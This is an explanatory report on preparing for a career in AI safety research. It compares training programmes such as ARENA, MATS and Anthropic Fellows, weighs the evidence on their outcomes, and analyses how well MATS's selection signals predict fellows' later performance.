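| PyTorch | Write a linear regression, which fits a line to data | It runs on a graphics processor in an online notebook |
| Transformers | Fill in a template for GPT-2 without copying and pasting | The code passes the tests supplied with it |
| Version control | Create an online repository, copy it to one's own computer and change a file | The change appears online |
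| An interpretability technique | Explain it to a language model that has a review of the field to hand | The model finds nothing more to correct |
| Statistics | Compare two samples of ratings from the same unsteered model | The learner can say how large a difference to expect from chance |

An AI assistant can pass the GPT-2 tests within minutes, so the rule against copying now matters more than the tests. A learner can also keep adding exit tasks, just as they can keep adding books.

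A time limit such as Nanda's one month keeps preparation from becoming endless, because people don't have to feel ready before they stop. But the limit is arbitrary, and someone who reaches it may still lack something important. A sensible rule is to stop at the limit or when the tasks are done, whichever comes first, but to finish the statistics task even if it runs past the limit, because the first experiments depend on it.

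Choosing a project before a course helps learners avoid an endless chain of prerequisites. Commenters on one forum compared this to lazy evaluation in programming, where a program computes a value only when it is needed. Similarly, a learner can look up orthonormal matrices when an experiment requires them and use the knowledge that day, which should also make it easier to remember.

Other people can also shorten the list of prerequisites. The software engineer asked staff at the labs they hoped to join for comments on the study plan, then dropped many prerequisites. The engineer learned mathematics alongside machine learning instead of finishing it first. The plan also left time for a subfield to be chosen later, and the engineer used that time to switch from reinforcement learning to transformers after seeing that transformers mattered more.

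Sweigart thinks that telling beginners to "work on your own projects" is poor advice by itself. They have used many apps but have no idea how long it takes to build one, so they nearly always choose something too large. Sweigart suggests retyping a tiny program until it works, then writing something similar from an empty file. Finishing three or four of these small projects is more satisfying than spending two months on half of a large one. OpenAI's *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher* gives similar advice for reinforcement learning, where beginners who start with too many components can lose weeks to debugging. In alignment, a newcomer could reproduce a published steering vector before trying to steer a model towards honesty.

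Nanda thinks a weekend project is much more informative than reading papers for finding out whether someone likes the work, though it is less useful for judging which research area matters most. The software engineer only found out that they disliked interpretability work after finishing MATS and accepting six months of funding for it. In a two-week research sprint in the field, they tried the obvious techniques and then didn't know what to do next, and the daily work felt like drudgery. When they moved to evaluations, which measure what models can do, they solved problems more easily and enjoyed them. The UK government's AI task force later hired them. A bad weekend may come from a bad project, so a newcomer could test two areas for the same length of time and compare them.

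Partners help most with motivation. *My suggestions on beginner steps in AI alignment* recommends working with people near one's own level, who can hold each other accountable and help when one gets stuck. The failed sprint shows why the level matters. The engineer's teammate had already thought about the project and lived in a time zone that put him a day ahead. After a week the teammate was doing most of the work, and when they separated, the engineer had no idea how to continue. Someone without a partner can set a deadline instead. *We do not live by course alone* recommends one "measured in weeks, not months", and gives the example of a short policy memo that took about a month of part-time work.

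According to Sweigart, publishing small results makes people finish them, even if nobody reads the post and it appears under a false name. *My suggestions* adds that readers' comments help people drop bad ideas quickly, although its author admits to having many unpublished drafts. For people who fear criticism, publishing can become one more thing to prepare for. The researcher with the doctorate worried so much about leaving an argument open to attack that they put off public statements and called it prudence. Nanda suggests that people intimidated by publishing start with a private document for a few friends. This would probably have been enough for the research assistant who hid drafts from MacAskill.

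### When the advice reaches the wrong reader

All these remedies assume that the person is preparing too much. A career adviser urged newcomers on a forum to stop adding prerequisites and do a project. One reader agreed that too many people hold back, but added that too many others start too soon. Some would do better to work through a course such as *Spinning Up* before attempting a reinforcement learning project.

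Another reader answered that just-in-time learning already covers this case, since people can start the project, discover that they are hopelessly out of their depth, and then take the course. The first reader replied that they may never discover it. Reinforcement learning programs sometimes silently cap large rewards. If the cap is 1, a reward of 10 for completing a task and a reward of 2 for making progress both become 1. A beginner who chose those numbers carefully sees the training fail and may conclude that machine learning is a matter of adjusting settings until something works. They may also not know that a standard tool exists for plotting training curves. A good course teaches such details in the right order.

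The adviser still thought that people who were unsure should start with the harder option, since they could always fall back on the course. That is reasonable when failure is obvious. But in the happiness experiment, a beginner whose vector encodes prompt length instead of happiness still gets a plausible graph, and so has no reason to switch to the course.

Some people notice gaps in their foundations and go back to fill them. In *deco's quick takes*, deco describes finding that their grasp of the prerequisites for ARENA's material was shaky and deciding to learn them properly. ARENA encourages participants to skim the reading and finish a set of exercises in a day, but deco preferred to make flashcards, read more widely and go through a copy of the syllabus more slowly. This may have been the right choice, because deco had tried the exercises first. But the same plan could also go on for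 years, since "actually understanding" a topic has no obvious end.

In *Should You Reverse Any Advice You Hear?* (2014), Scott Alexander explains that general advice often reaches people who don't need it, because people prefer groups and writers who approve of what they already do. A blog that warns against careless marriages, for example, probably has few careless readers. Alexander suggests considering the opposite advice if roughly as many people need it as need the original and the reader has chosen to be in the audience for the original. He does not recommend reversing all advice, and he makes an exception for feedback about a particular person.

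His rule is hard to apply here, because advice to start early can attract opposite kinds of reader. Impatient people enjoy hearing that they can skip the mathematics, but people who read essay after essay about how to begin are also likely to find ones that tell them to stop reading. A newcomer therefore learns more from looking at what they have recently done than from noticing which advice appeals to them.

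| What to look at | Sign of too much preparation | Sign of too little |
|---|---|---|
| The last month's work | Notes and finished chapters, but no experiment that could have failed | Several experiments, but no idea why they worked or failed |
| The next topic | No particular task needs it | The same gap has stopped two projects |
| The last bug | There wasn't one | It disappeared after random changes |
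| The last good result | It is still in a private folder, waiting for improvements | Nobody has compared it with a baseline |

Nobody has tested how well these signs work. A stronger check is to spend two days reproducing a small published result, using an assistant for explanations but not for the whole solution. Someone who succeeds can stop preparing and choose a project. Someone who gets stuck but can name what they don't know should study that and continue. Someone who gets a different result and can't think of a possible reason, or doesn't notice the difference, would probably benefit from a structured course.

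A person may prepare too much in one subject and too little in another. The software engineer studied more mathematics than their work required, yet chose between two mentors without first talking to either about their plans. The engineer later learned that one mentor had been working on evaluations of GPT-4, and thought knowing this might have changed their decision.

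## How training programmes combine study and research

Training programmes differ widely in how they divide time between study and research. ARENA participants spend about four fifths of their time on exercises, while many MATS fellows settle on a research project by the second week. Much of this difference comes from what the organisers expect people to know when they arrive.

| Programme | Needed at the start | Study and exercises | Research | Usual product |
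|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Basic coding, for the project | 30-hour course | 25-hour sprint | A published write-up |
| ARENA | Good Python and some machine learning | Three or four weeks | One week | A short project |
| SPAR | Skills that match a project | No separate phase | 5–20 hours a week for three months | A paper or preprint |
| MATS, empirical track | Ability to design and run experiments | Workshops and talks | 10–12 weeks, full-time | A paper, software tool or set of tests |
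| Nanda's MATS stream | A research task of about 12 hours | Three weeks, part-time | Two weeks, then 12 more for about a quarter of the group | A paper |
| Anthropic Fellows | Strong Python | No separate phase | Four months | A paper or other public work |

### Programmes that begin with study

ARENA held its eighth course in London from May 25 to June 26, 2026. An optional first week covered PyTorch, gradients and simple networks, and only two people skipped it. The next three weeks covered transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and evaluations of language models. Participants heard a lecture in the morning, then wrote code in pairs and called over a teaching assistant when they got stuck. In the fifth week they did a short research project and attended careers talks.

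This timetable prevents anyone from studying one topic for months, but it also leaves gaps. Some participants said they and others got through only about half of the interpretability material. Around ten of the 26 who finished the course criticised the lectures, mostly for going too fast. Some also wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation good, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. The happiness experiment depended on these subjects, and coding exercises with known solutions probably teach them less well than they teach techniques.

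ARENA's organisers do not consider it a true entry-level programme. Of the 26 participants, twelve held or were pursuing doctorates and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. Before starting, participants rated their knowledge of neural networks at 5.7 out of 10 on average. One week of basics may be enough for people with this background, but that is not evidence that a complete beginner needs only a week.

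BlueDot Impact splits its training almost equally between a 30-hour course and a 25-hour project sprint. Anyone can follow the project guide without applying. People who join a cohort also get help choosing a project and limiting its scope, someone to hold them accountable, and quick feedback.

### Programmes that begin with research

SPAR participants apply to particular projects, and each mentor decides whom to accept. SPAR doesn't require research experience, and many participants have none, but mentors often want a specific skill, such as fine-tuning models or data analysis. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects and ran from February 16 to May 16. Participants could put in between about 65 and 260 hours in total. The projects end with an online conference where participants present their results. Mentors give between two and ten hours a week. SPAR looks for mentors with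 about as much research experience as a late doctoral student or a MATS fellow, so they are often only a few years ahead of the people they supervise, like the postdocs whose involvement was associated with steady progress among biology students.

MATS asks fellows for 40 hours a week over 12 weeks. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, who helps when a project stalls. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their work at the end. The next round, which runs from January 19 to April 10, 2027, pays a stipend of $6,400 a month and provides up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects.

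In two of the groups on the MATS empirical track, researchers present possible projects at the start. Fellows then have about a week to try some of them before stating their preferences, and they begin their assigned project in the second week. This trial week resembles Nanda's mini-project stage, except that experienced researchers have already chosen the questions.

MATS reports that about 75% of fellows continue after the first twelve weeks into a funded extension of six to twelve months, and that the extension makes up around 60% of all the time people spend in the fellowship. Some papers that people attribute to a three-month programme therefore took closer to a year.

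Nanda adds a short period of preparation to his own MATS stream. In the round that began in September 2025, participants spent the first three weeks of a five-week online phase studying part-time. They read, attended talks and did projects of a few days each, mostly under their own direction. They then worked in pairs on a two-week, full-time research sprint, which Nanda largely relied on to choose the eight or so who continued. The preparation can also help those who don't continue. In an earlier 2025 cohort, five of them found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints.

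Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months. Mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and shape the project with them. Fellows get about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic does not require a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience. According to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), the main technical requirement is strong Python. Petri, the audit the Anthropic team used in its study of deception, came out of this fellowship.

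Someone who took ARENA's full course and then a 12-week MATS fellowship would spend four weeks on exercises and 13 on research. That is close to starting research early, but only for someone who already programs well enough to get into both programmes.

### What mentors add

Nanda meets weekly with a pair of fellows for a total of 18 hours over 12 weeks, while the pair works about 960 hours at 40 hours a week each. This small amount of supervision can make a large difference because a project depends on a few decisions that beginners make badly.

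Mentors can help newcomers choose a research question. A mentor who pitches a project has usually considered whether others have already answered the question and whether an affordable experiment could settle it. They can also suggest papers and techniques that the newcomer has missed.

Mentors also catch errors early. Two fellows who overlook a difference in prompt length in the second week may have to repeat eight weeks of work if they discover it while writing up in the tenth, but they lose only a few days if their mentor asks about it at the next meeting. One MATS mentor reviews each fellow's research log every week and encourages daily updates, which should expose more errors than discussing finished graphs.

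Beginners find it particularly hard to abandon a failing project. They don't know whether a month without results is normal, and stopping leaves them with nothing to show for it. A mentor helps because they have seen more projects succeed and fail, and they haven't worked on this one for a month. The timetable helps too, because a two-week sprint or a research plan forces people to decide whether to continue.

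Mentors are less willing to teach programming than to guide research. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, tells MATS applicants that it is easier for him to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch how to execute fast. This explains why entry requirements emphasise coding so much more than research experience, and how people new to research can publish within months. They contribute hundreds of hours of competent work and rely on their mentors for the judgement they have not yet developed.

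These newcomers are rarely beginners in every respect. Of 33 recent fellows in Nanda's stream, seven were undergraduates and five were former software engineers, but 13 were master's students, doctoral students, recent doctoral graduates or postdocs in machine learning. A paper written with a mentor is also only weak evidence that the fellow could have chosen and completed the project alone.

### Gains in skill

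ARENA asked all 26 people who finished its 2026 summer course to rate their abilities before and after. It also asked how long they would have needed to learn each week's material equally well on their own.

| Week | Average rating before (of 10) | Average rating after | Estimated weeks to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
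| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Ratings for specific tasks rose even more. Participants' confidence in building one common type of reinforcement learning agent went from 3.3 to 7.9. But they had just built one with a teaching assistant nearby, and nobody tested whether they could do it again a month later.

By these estimates, ARENA taught 9.6 weeks of material in four weeks. The previous cohort, in January 2026, gave a similar estimate of 9.4 weeks. But participants in both cohorts were guessing about something they had not done. A significant minority of the summer participants also said afterwards that they had underestimated themselves at the start, which would make their gains look larger than they were.

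Participants probably learned a good deal from ARENA, since five weeks of full-time practice would teach most people something. But there was no comparison group, so the figures can't show how much they would have learned from the same exercises at home. Such a group can change the conclusions considerably, as it did for the doctoral boot camps. One participant thought the main benefit was not faster learning but "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

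### Papers and jobs

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 203 of 295 fellows (69%) from the fifth to eighth cohorts had at least one publication after the programme. Only 12 of 87 fellows from the ninth cohort did, but they had had about six months to publish, compared with about two years for the sixth cohort.

Among people who stayed for an extension, 75% had published, compared with 59% of those who did not stay. These figures assume that the records list the people who stayed separately, as they appear to. The extension probably helps people finish papers, but MATS also chose who could stay, partly on the quality of their work by then.

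Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025, and that over 65% have published work from it. More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time. Anthropic said in an earlier job advertisement that over 40% had received an offer, which is compatible with the lower figure because some people turn offers down. Both hiring figures depend on Anthropic's hiring decisions as well as its training, because the fellowship gives the company four months to assess each person.

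MATS also reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. According to a MATS announcement, this figure covers people who graduated before 2025, so it excludes the larger recent cohorts. LASR Labs, a similar full-time programme in London, reports 90% for its alumni and says that a leading conference accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort.

None of these figures has a comparison group either. The programmes select people who are able, motivated and already interested in AI safety. Many of them would have found such work anyway, though nobody knows what share. If 60% of MATS fellows would have done so without the fellowship, an 80% success rate would mean that MATS added 20 people in every 100. If 75% would have, it would mean that MATS added five.

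According to ARENA's report, six of the 26 participants in its summer course left with full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months. All six had their offers before the course began, so this 23% placement rate can't be attributed to the course. Two other participants had entered hiring processes as a direct result of attending, which is better evidence of what ARENA contributed.

Surveys of former participants add another bias, because successful people may be more willing to reply. In a 2025 MATS survey of 123 alumni, 32 people credited the fellowship with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Answers about credentials and contacts outnumbered those about skill by more than two to one. So even if MATS improves people's job prospects, it may do so largely by making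 their existing abilities visible.

The survey's employment figures are less useful. The published table lists all 18 respondents from one cohort as working at leading AI companies, which is hard to believe. The accompanying text also gives a much lower range than the table for work at safety organisations. MATS itself advises treating the survey as an upper bound on the programme's effect.

Programmes could get better evidence with fairly little effort. MATS (2026) reports about 63 people on the waiting list for its summer 2026 round. Those who never got a place would make a reasonable comparison group because they came close to admission, and MATS could count their papers and jobs in the same way as its fellows'. Admitting borderline applicants by lottery would provide even better evidence.

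### Learning without a place

Most applicants do not get into these programmes. MATS made about 120 offers to roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, a rate of 5.5%, and says its rate is usually about 4–7%. ARENA received 571 applications for its summer 2026 course. Its report gives the number selected as 30 in one place and 35 in another, so the rate was 5 or 6%.

SPAR is easier to enter, especially for people who apply to many projects. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of those who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 20% for three to five and 33% for six to ten. People who sent more applications may also have been better qualified, so the benefit of applying to more projects is probably smaller than this difference. The most popular project attracted 249 applications and the least popular had five, so a newcomer who applies only to famous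 mentors makes admission needlessly difficult.

A single rejection is a poor reason to return to studying foundations. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending about 60 hours on applications to seven programmes. The MATS application alone took 22 hours, nearly as long as BlueDot's entire project sprint. MATS rejected yeedrag, but ERA, which yeedrag believes accepts around 1% of applicants, made an offer. SPAR also rejected yeedrag, then reversed the decision after two mentors asked why yeedrag was not on their projects.

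People with jobs or families have some part-time options. SPAR accepts people who can commit five hours a week, and TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week programme for those who cannot leave work or home for a full-time fellowship.

The exercises are the easiest part of a programme to do alone. SPAR advises technical applicants to work through the ARENA curriculum and replicate papers. By participants' estimates, the whole curriculum would take about 380 hours, or nine months at ten hours a week. Few people need all of it before a first project. Someone who wants to study steering vectors could do the material on transformers and leave reinforcement learning, which had the longest estimate, until a project requires it.

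Newcomers can do part of a mentor's job for one another. Two or three people could meet each week, show one another their raw outputs, and suggest other explanations for each result. At the start of each project, they could also set a date when the members not working on it will decide whether it should continue, since they will find it easier to stop. The group can take its questions from the lists of open problems that researchers such as Nanda publish.

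Peers are less likely to recognise a fault none of them has met before, or to know that a line of research is going out of fashion. Newcomers need someone experienced for this, but not necessarily for long. A newcomer who can't find a mentor could ask a researcher for an hour of criticism before running the main experiment, when the design is still easy to change.

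## Signals that someone is ready, and how well they predict

People who learn alone or with peers can use readiness signals to judge when to stop preparing. These are observable achievements that experienced people accept as evidence that someone can do useful research. The level of achievement needed depends on what the person wants to do next.

| Next step | Signal | Whose test |
|---|---|---|
| A first project | Finishes and debugs a simple program alone | BlueDot Impact |
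| A first interpretability project | Codes the core techniques and can explain them | Neel Nanda |
| Research under a mentor | Makes progress on a research problem in 12 to 20 hours and writes it up | Neel Nanda |
| A job as a research engineer | Reproduces a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours | DeepMind, around 2022 |
| A job as a software engineer in AI safety | Adds a complex feature to a major machine learning library, or fixes a very serious bug, within weeks | An Anthropic hiring manager, 2023 or earlier |

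### Ready for a first project

For its project sprint, BlueDot Impact wants people who are comfortable with coding, either from a job or from a few completed projects. Its mentors don't teach programming. Someone who can follow a tutorial but is lost at the first unexpected error is not ready by this standard. AI assistants have made this signal harder to judge, since almost anyone can now produce a working program. Newcomers could test themselves by spending an afternoon trying to fix a small bug without an assistant.

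Nanda's standard also includes the techniques from his first month of study, such as linear probes and activation patching. Neither signal shows whether a person can choose a good question.

### Ready for mentored research

Nanda's 2025 MATS application included a 12-hour research task on an interpretability problem of the applicant's choice, though applicants could take up to 20 hours, plus two more to summarise their write-up. In his ideal application, the applicant teaches him something new by identifying a hypothesis, collecting evidence for and against it, and explaining both clearly. He grades the choice of problem and the decisions made during the project, as well as technical skill, scepticism and writing. For example, an applicant who steered GPT-2 towards happiness and reported a rising score would show some technical skill. If they also found that a vector made from shuffled prompts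 raised the score almost as much, their application would probably be better, even though the result would be less exciting.

The time limit makes applications easier to compare and stops people from gaining an advantage by spending months on theirs. Nanda also accepts existing work, but holds it to a higher standard. He considers the task a fairly realistic simulation of research, but calls his judgements very noisy.

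Most other MATS streams rely more on standard tests. For the round that begins in January 2027, MATS set a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants who advanced in the empirical track took one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Some mentors then add their own interviews and work tests. MATS also advises applicants to have visible work, such as papers, blog posts or open-source code, and specific references from well-known researchers or other reputable professionals.

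### Ready for a job

The two employers' tests come from the 80,000 Hours career guide. DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview people who passed its test and shared its interests. The Anthropic manager would want to interview someone straight away if they could make a substantial contribution to a major library with a few weeks' work. Candidates who passed either test would still have to get through the hiring process.

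A few hundred hours is also a generous allowance for reproducing one paper. Three hundred hours is about a month and a half of full-time work, or seven months at ten hours a week.

Both tests are at least three years old, and neither company seems to have published a newer version. The companies assumed that anyone who finished such a task could write the code. Claude now writes more than 90% of Anthropic's own code, so finishing either test probably no longer shows that a candidate can code, unless they work without an agent.

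Reproducing a paper can still reveal something about a candidate's judgement. Papers leave out details, and a first attempt often doesn't match the published result. The candidate then has to work out whether the cause is a bug, a missing detail or a fault in the original. An interviewer could ask what they checked and why they stopped checking. A fix to a well-known library also keeps some value as a signal, because the maintainers have to review it before accepting it.

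A finished project can help a candidate get an interview too. A guide from BlueDot Impact cites conversations with several hiring managers who made offers to candidates, or moved them ahead in the process, because of excellent projects. The guide recommends spending at least a full day on the write-up, since readers use it to judge how well the person understands the work. Managers are more likely to mention the projects that impressed them than the many that didn't, so it is hard to know how often a project helps.

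Other roles have different signals. According to 80,000 Hours, an aspiring research lead who wants to enter a top-20 machine learning doctorate probably needs something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. For theorists, a good sign is that they could have got into a top-10 doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had aimed for it. The Alignment Research Center, which hires theorists, was open around 2023 to people with no research background. It looked for creativity, experience with algorithms or proofs, broad mathematical knowledge, and a lot of prior thought about alignment.

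### What Perez values in a collaborator

Ethan Perez has published rough weights for judging the people he works with on experimental alignment research:

| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Implementing ideas quickly | 45% |
| Getting things to work | 25% |
| Day-to-day direction of the project | 10% |
| High-level direction | 10% |
| Communicating clearly | 5% |
| Other qualities, such as being a good teammate | 5% |

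The first two rows make up the 70% that Perez gives to getting ideas to work quickly. Someone who excels at the first can discuss an idea one day and report the next day whether it worked. The second includes working out why a method fails and choosing sensible next steps between weekly meetings.

These are targets rather than entry requirements. Perez only recently began to meet some of them, after five years of research, but thinks most people could become good or very good at them with 6 to 18 months of practice. Perez also puts more weight on execution for junior collaborators, because the supervisor usually sets the direction of their first project.

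Perez's list doesn't include mathematics, which fits the case for starting early. But the list excludes interpretability, where mathematics may matter more, and it reflects one supervisor's preferences. Perez wrote it when GPT-4 was still a standard model for experiments. Agents now implement ideas for everyone, so a candidate's implementation speed is probably a weaker signal than it was then, and their decisions about what to run are a stronger one.

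### Data on MATS applicants

The evidence for nearly all of these signals comes from people's experience of hiring or mentoring. To find out whether a signal predicts performance, a programme has to record it when people apply and compare it with how they do later.

The most detailed attempt is a set of 31 analyses of applications to MATS, generated on May 10, 2026. The website that hosts them names no author or publisher. The analyses use confidential application records and mentors' ratings, and they recommend changes to MATS's next selection round, so someone working at or for MATS almost certainly produced them. One technical note refers to an instruction file for Claude's coding agent, which suggests an AI did part of the work. The text contradicts the tables in a few places, and the tables are safer to rely on.

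The analyses measure success in several ways that are easy to confuse. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* counts an applicant as "ranked" if at least one research group listed them as someone it would take. Mentors ranked 189 applicants for summer 2026, but MATS had only about 120 places. Being ranked or admitted shows that selectors liked an application, but only the ratings mentors gave during the programme show what they thought of the person's research.

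Two statistics describe how well a signal predicts these outcomes. The first, AUC (area under the curve), is for outcomes with two possibilities, such as admission or rejection. It is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher on the test than a randomly chosen rejected one. If two admitted applicants scored 80 and 60, and three rejected ones scored 70, 50 and 40, the admitted applicant scored higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A test that predicts no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

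The second is a rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same people. With n people and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five fellows rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on a coding test, and their mentors rank them 2nd, 1st, 4th, 3rd and 5th. Four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences in rank sum to 4, and Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A correlation of 1 means the orderings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

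### The coding test

MATS used the same commercial coding test, from the company CodeSignal, in three cohorts before summer 2026. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admission and with mentors' later ratings:

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
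| Eighth | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Ninth | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

People who did well on the test were much more likely to be admitted, but among those admitted, scores barely predicted mentors' ratings. Each of the three cohorts is too small to establish this alone. Pooling them gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.23 to 0.06, so a strong positive relationship among fellows is very unlikely.

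It is not surprising that the test scores predicted admission, because reviewers probably considered them when deciding whom to admit.

The second half is easy to misread as proof that coding doesn't matter. Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, and this can hide a real benefit. Imagine 400 applicants, 100 for each combination of good or poor coding and good or poor research skills. Good coding adds one point to a person's later rating and good research skills add two:

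| Coding | Research skills | Later rating | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 3 | Yes |
| Good | Poor | 1 | Yes |
| Poor | Good | 2 | Yes |
| Poor | Poor | 0 | No |

Among all 400, the good coders would average 2 points and the poor coders 1. But the programme rejects people who are poor at both coding and research. Among those it admits, the good coders still average 2, and so do the poor coders, because every poor coder it admits has good research skills. The correlation between coding and ratings in the admitted group is therefore zero, even though being good at coding adds a point to anyone's rating.

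In all three cohorts at MATS, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for commitment to the programme's mission (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). This may be because MATS admitted some people mainly for their coding and others mainly for their interest in safety.

Selection also weakens correlations in a simpler way, by narrowing the range of scores. If nearly everyone admitted scored between 85 and 95, the differences between them are small, and luck on the day accounts for a larger share of those differences. Similarly, height helps a lot in basketball, but among professionals it is a poor predictor of who plays best.

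MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* shows how much a score's measured accuracy can depend on which applicants are included. For summer 2026, MATS combined language-model ratings of each applicant's research, technical and soft skills into one score. The score predicted which applicants mentors would rank, with an AUC of 0.82 among all empirical applicants and 0.68 among those who reached the final stage. The higher figure is inflated because MATS used the score to decide who advanced, and mentors could not rank people they never saw. The lower figure covers a narrower range of applicants, so it probably understates how informative the score is for applicants in general.

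The coding test also helped MATS find some people whom the overall score would have missed. MATS advanced 14 applicants to the final stage through a separate route based on their coding scores, and mentors ranked five of them. Mentors ranked none of the 14 applicants with the lowest overall scores among those who advanced normally. Both groups are tiny, and ranking is again a selector's opinion.

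The recommendation from the analyses is to drop the coding test or give it less weight. MATS still includes a coding assessment for January 2027, though it may be a different one. The results are a reason for newcomers to become competent programmers and then stop practising for coding tests unless a particular application requires one.

### How much an application reveals

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses several features of each application at once, including education, the coding score and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' ratings of publications and research independence. It reports R², the share of the variation in mentors' ratings that these features explain:

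R² = 1 − (squared errors when predicting from the application) ÷ (squared errors when always guessing the average)

Applications explain 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in fellows' ratings in the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts. The text's claim that the share is below 25% in every cohort is wrong for the eighth and ninth, though the average is about 23%. At 25%, predictions are not much better than guesses. If fellows' ratings typically differ from the average by one point, knowing everything in the application reduces the typical error only to √0.75, or about 0.87 points.

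Even these figures are probably too high. A formula fitted to a small group picks up coincidences, and seven meaningless features would explain about 13% of the variation among 55 people on average (7/54). The group sizes are also uncertain, because the detailed report lists 57 fellows from the seventh cohort, while MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists 37 for the same calculation.

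No single feature predicted ratings strongly in all three cohorts. Reviewers' ratings of research independence looked useful in the eighth and ninth cohorts, but MATS did not collect them for the seventh.

A record of earlier publications seems to be one of the better signals. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that applications predicted, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, which fellows would later publish. The publication record contributed most in the eighth and ninth cohorts. But MATS tested the formulas on the same people used to fit them, and one group had 21 fellows, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.97. It is also unsurprising that people who have published publish again, because they may have experienced co-authors or more time.

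The mentors' ratings may be part of the problem. Mentors score fellows on knowledge of the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. According to MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation in these four scores. Good fellows may be good at everything, but mentors may also let a general impression influence every score.

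Mentors' ratings don't agree well with other measures of performance, such as the grades reviewers give fellows' research plans. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these grades correlated with mentors' ratings at only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts, and practically not at all with later publications. A test can't predict all of these outcomes well if they barely agree with one another.

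Noise in the ratings also makes every signal look less predictive than it is. If half the variance in ratings came from differences between mentors and other noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.35. Nobody seems to have had two mentors independently rate the same fellows to measure this effect.

One MATS stream, run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI, gave applicants a five-hour research engineering task that MATS had not designed, so the results don't depend on mentors' opinions. In MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, 87 applicants' results correlated at 0.05 with MATS's overall score, 0.15 with the coding test and −0.17 with mathematics ratings, so applicants rated higher in mathematics tended to do slightly worse. Chance could explain all three correlations, and everyone had already passed several stages of selection, so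 this is weak evidence that the overall score fails to measure engineering ability.

Medicine has a similar problem. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues compared application data from five emergency medicine programmes with later assessments of the trainees. They expected weak correlations, but according to the paper's subtitle, selection factors "lack correlation with intern performance". These programmes, too, could assess only the people they had accepted.

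### What a rejection reveals

Because selection is noisy, competitive programmes turn away many people who would do well. As a rough calculation, suppose application scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how well people would perform (an R² of 25%), and both follow a bell curve. A programme that admits the top 5.5% of applications, MATS's rate for summer 2026, would then admit only about a quarter of the 5.5% of applicants who would perform best. With a correlation of 0.7, it would still admit only about 40% of them.

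The correlation among all applicants is unknown and could be higher than among those admitted. But according to the analysis, fine distinctions among the strongest applicants are largely guesswork, and selection can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed.

The scores seem to work for that purpose. Among empirical applicants for summer 2026, mentors ranked 29% of those in the top fifth by overall score, 8% in the next fifth, and at most 3% in each of the other fifths. An applicant rejected at the first stage by several programmes with low entry requirements therefore has some reason to look for a gap in their skills. Reaching the final stage without getting an offer is very weak evidence about whether someone needs more preparation. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it often accepts candidates after many attempts.

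Different selection methods can also give conflicting results for the same person. Fourteen trainees in Nanda's separate process had failed MATS's central review, yet mentors ranked 57% of them, mostly through his process. Without data on how these trainees did later, it is unclear which method was right.

### Which skills different mentors choose

Another group of analyses asks which qualities mentors looked for when they ranked people for summer 2026. MATS had set the weights in its overall score by judgement. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* fits new ones to the decisions mentors made about 480 final-stage applicants, of whom they ranked 65:

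| Quality | MATS's weight | Weight fitted to mentors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 50% | 57% |
| Machine learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

Research skills count for more when the experience is close to the work the applicant wants to do. Mentors also seem to have cared about mathematics more than MATS expected. The zero for machine learning engineering is harder to interpret because people who are good at it are often good software engineers too, and the calculation may assign most of the weight to one of the two skills.

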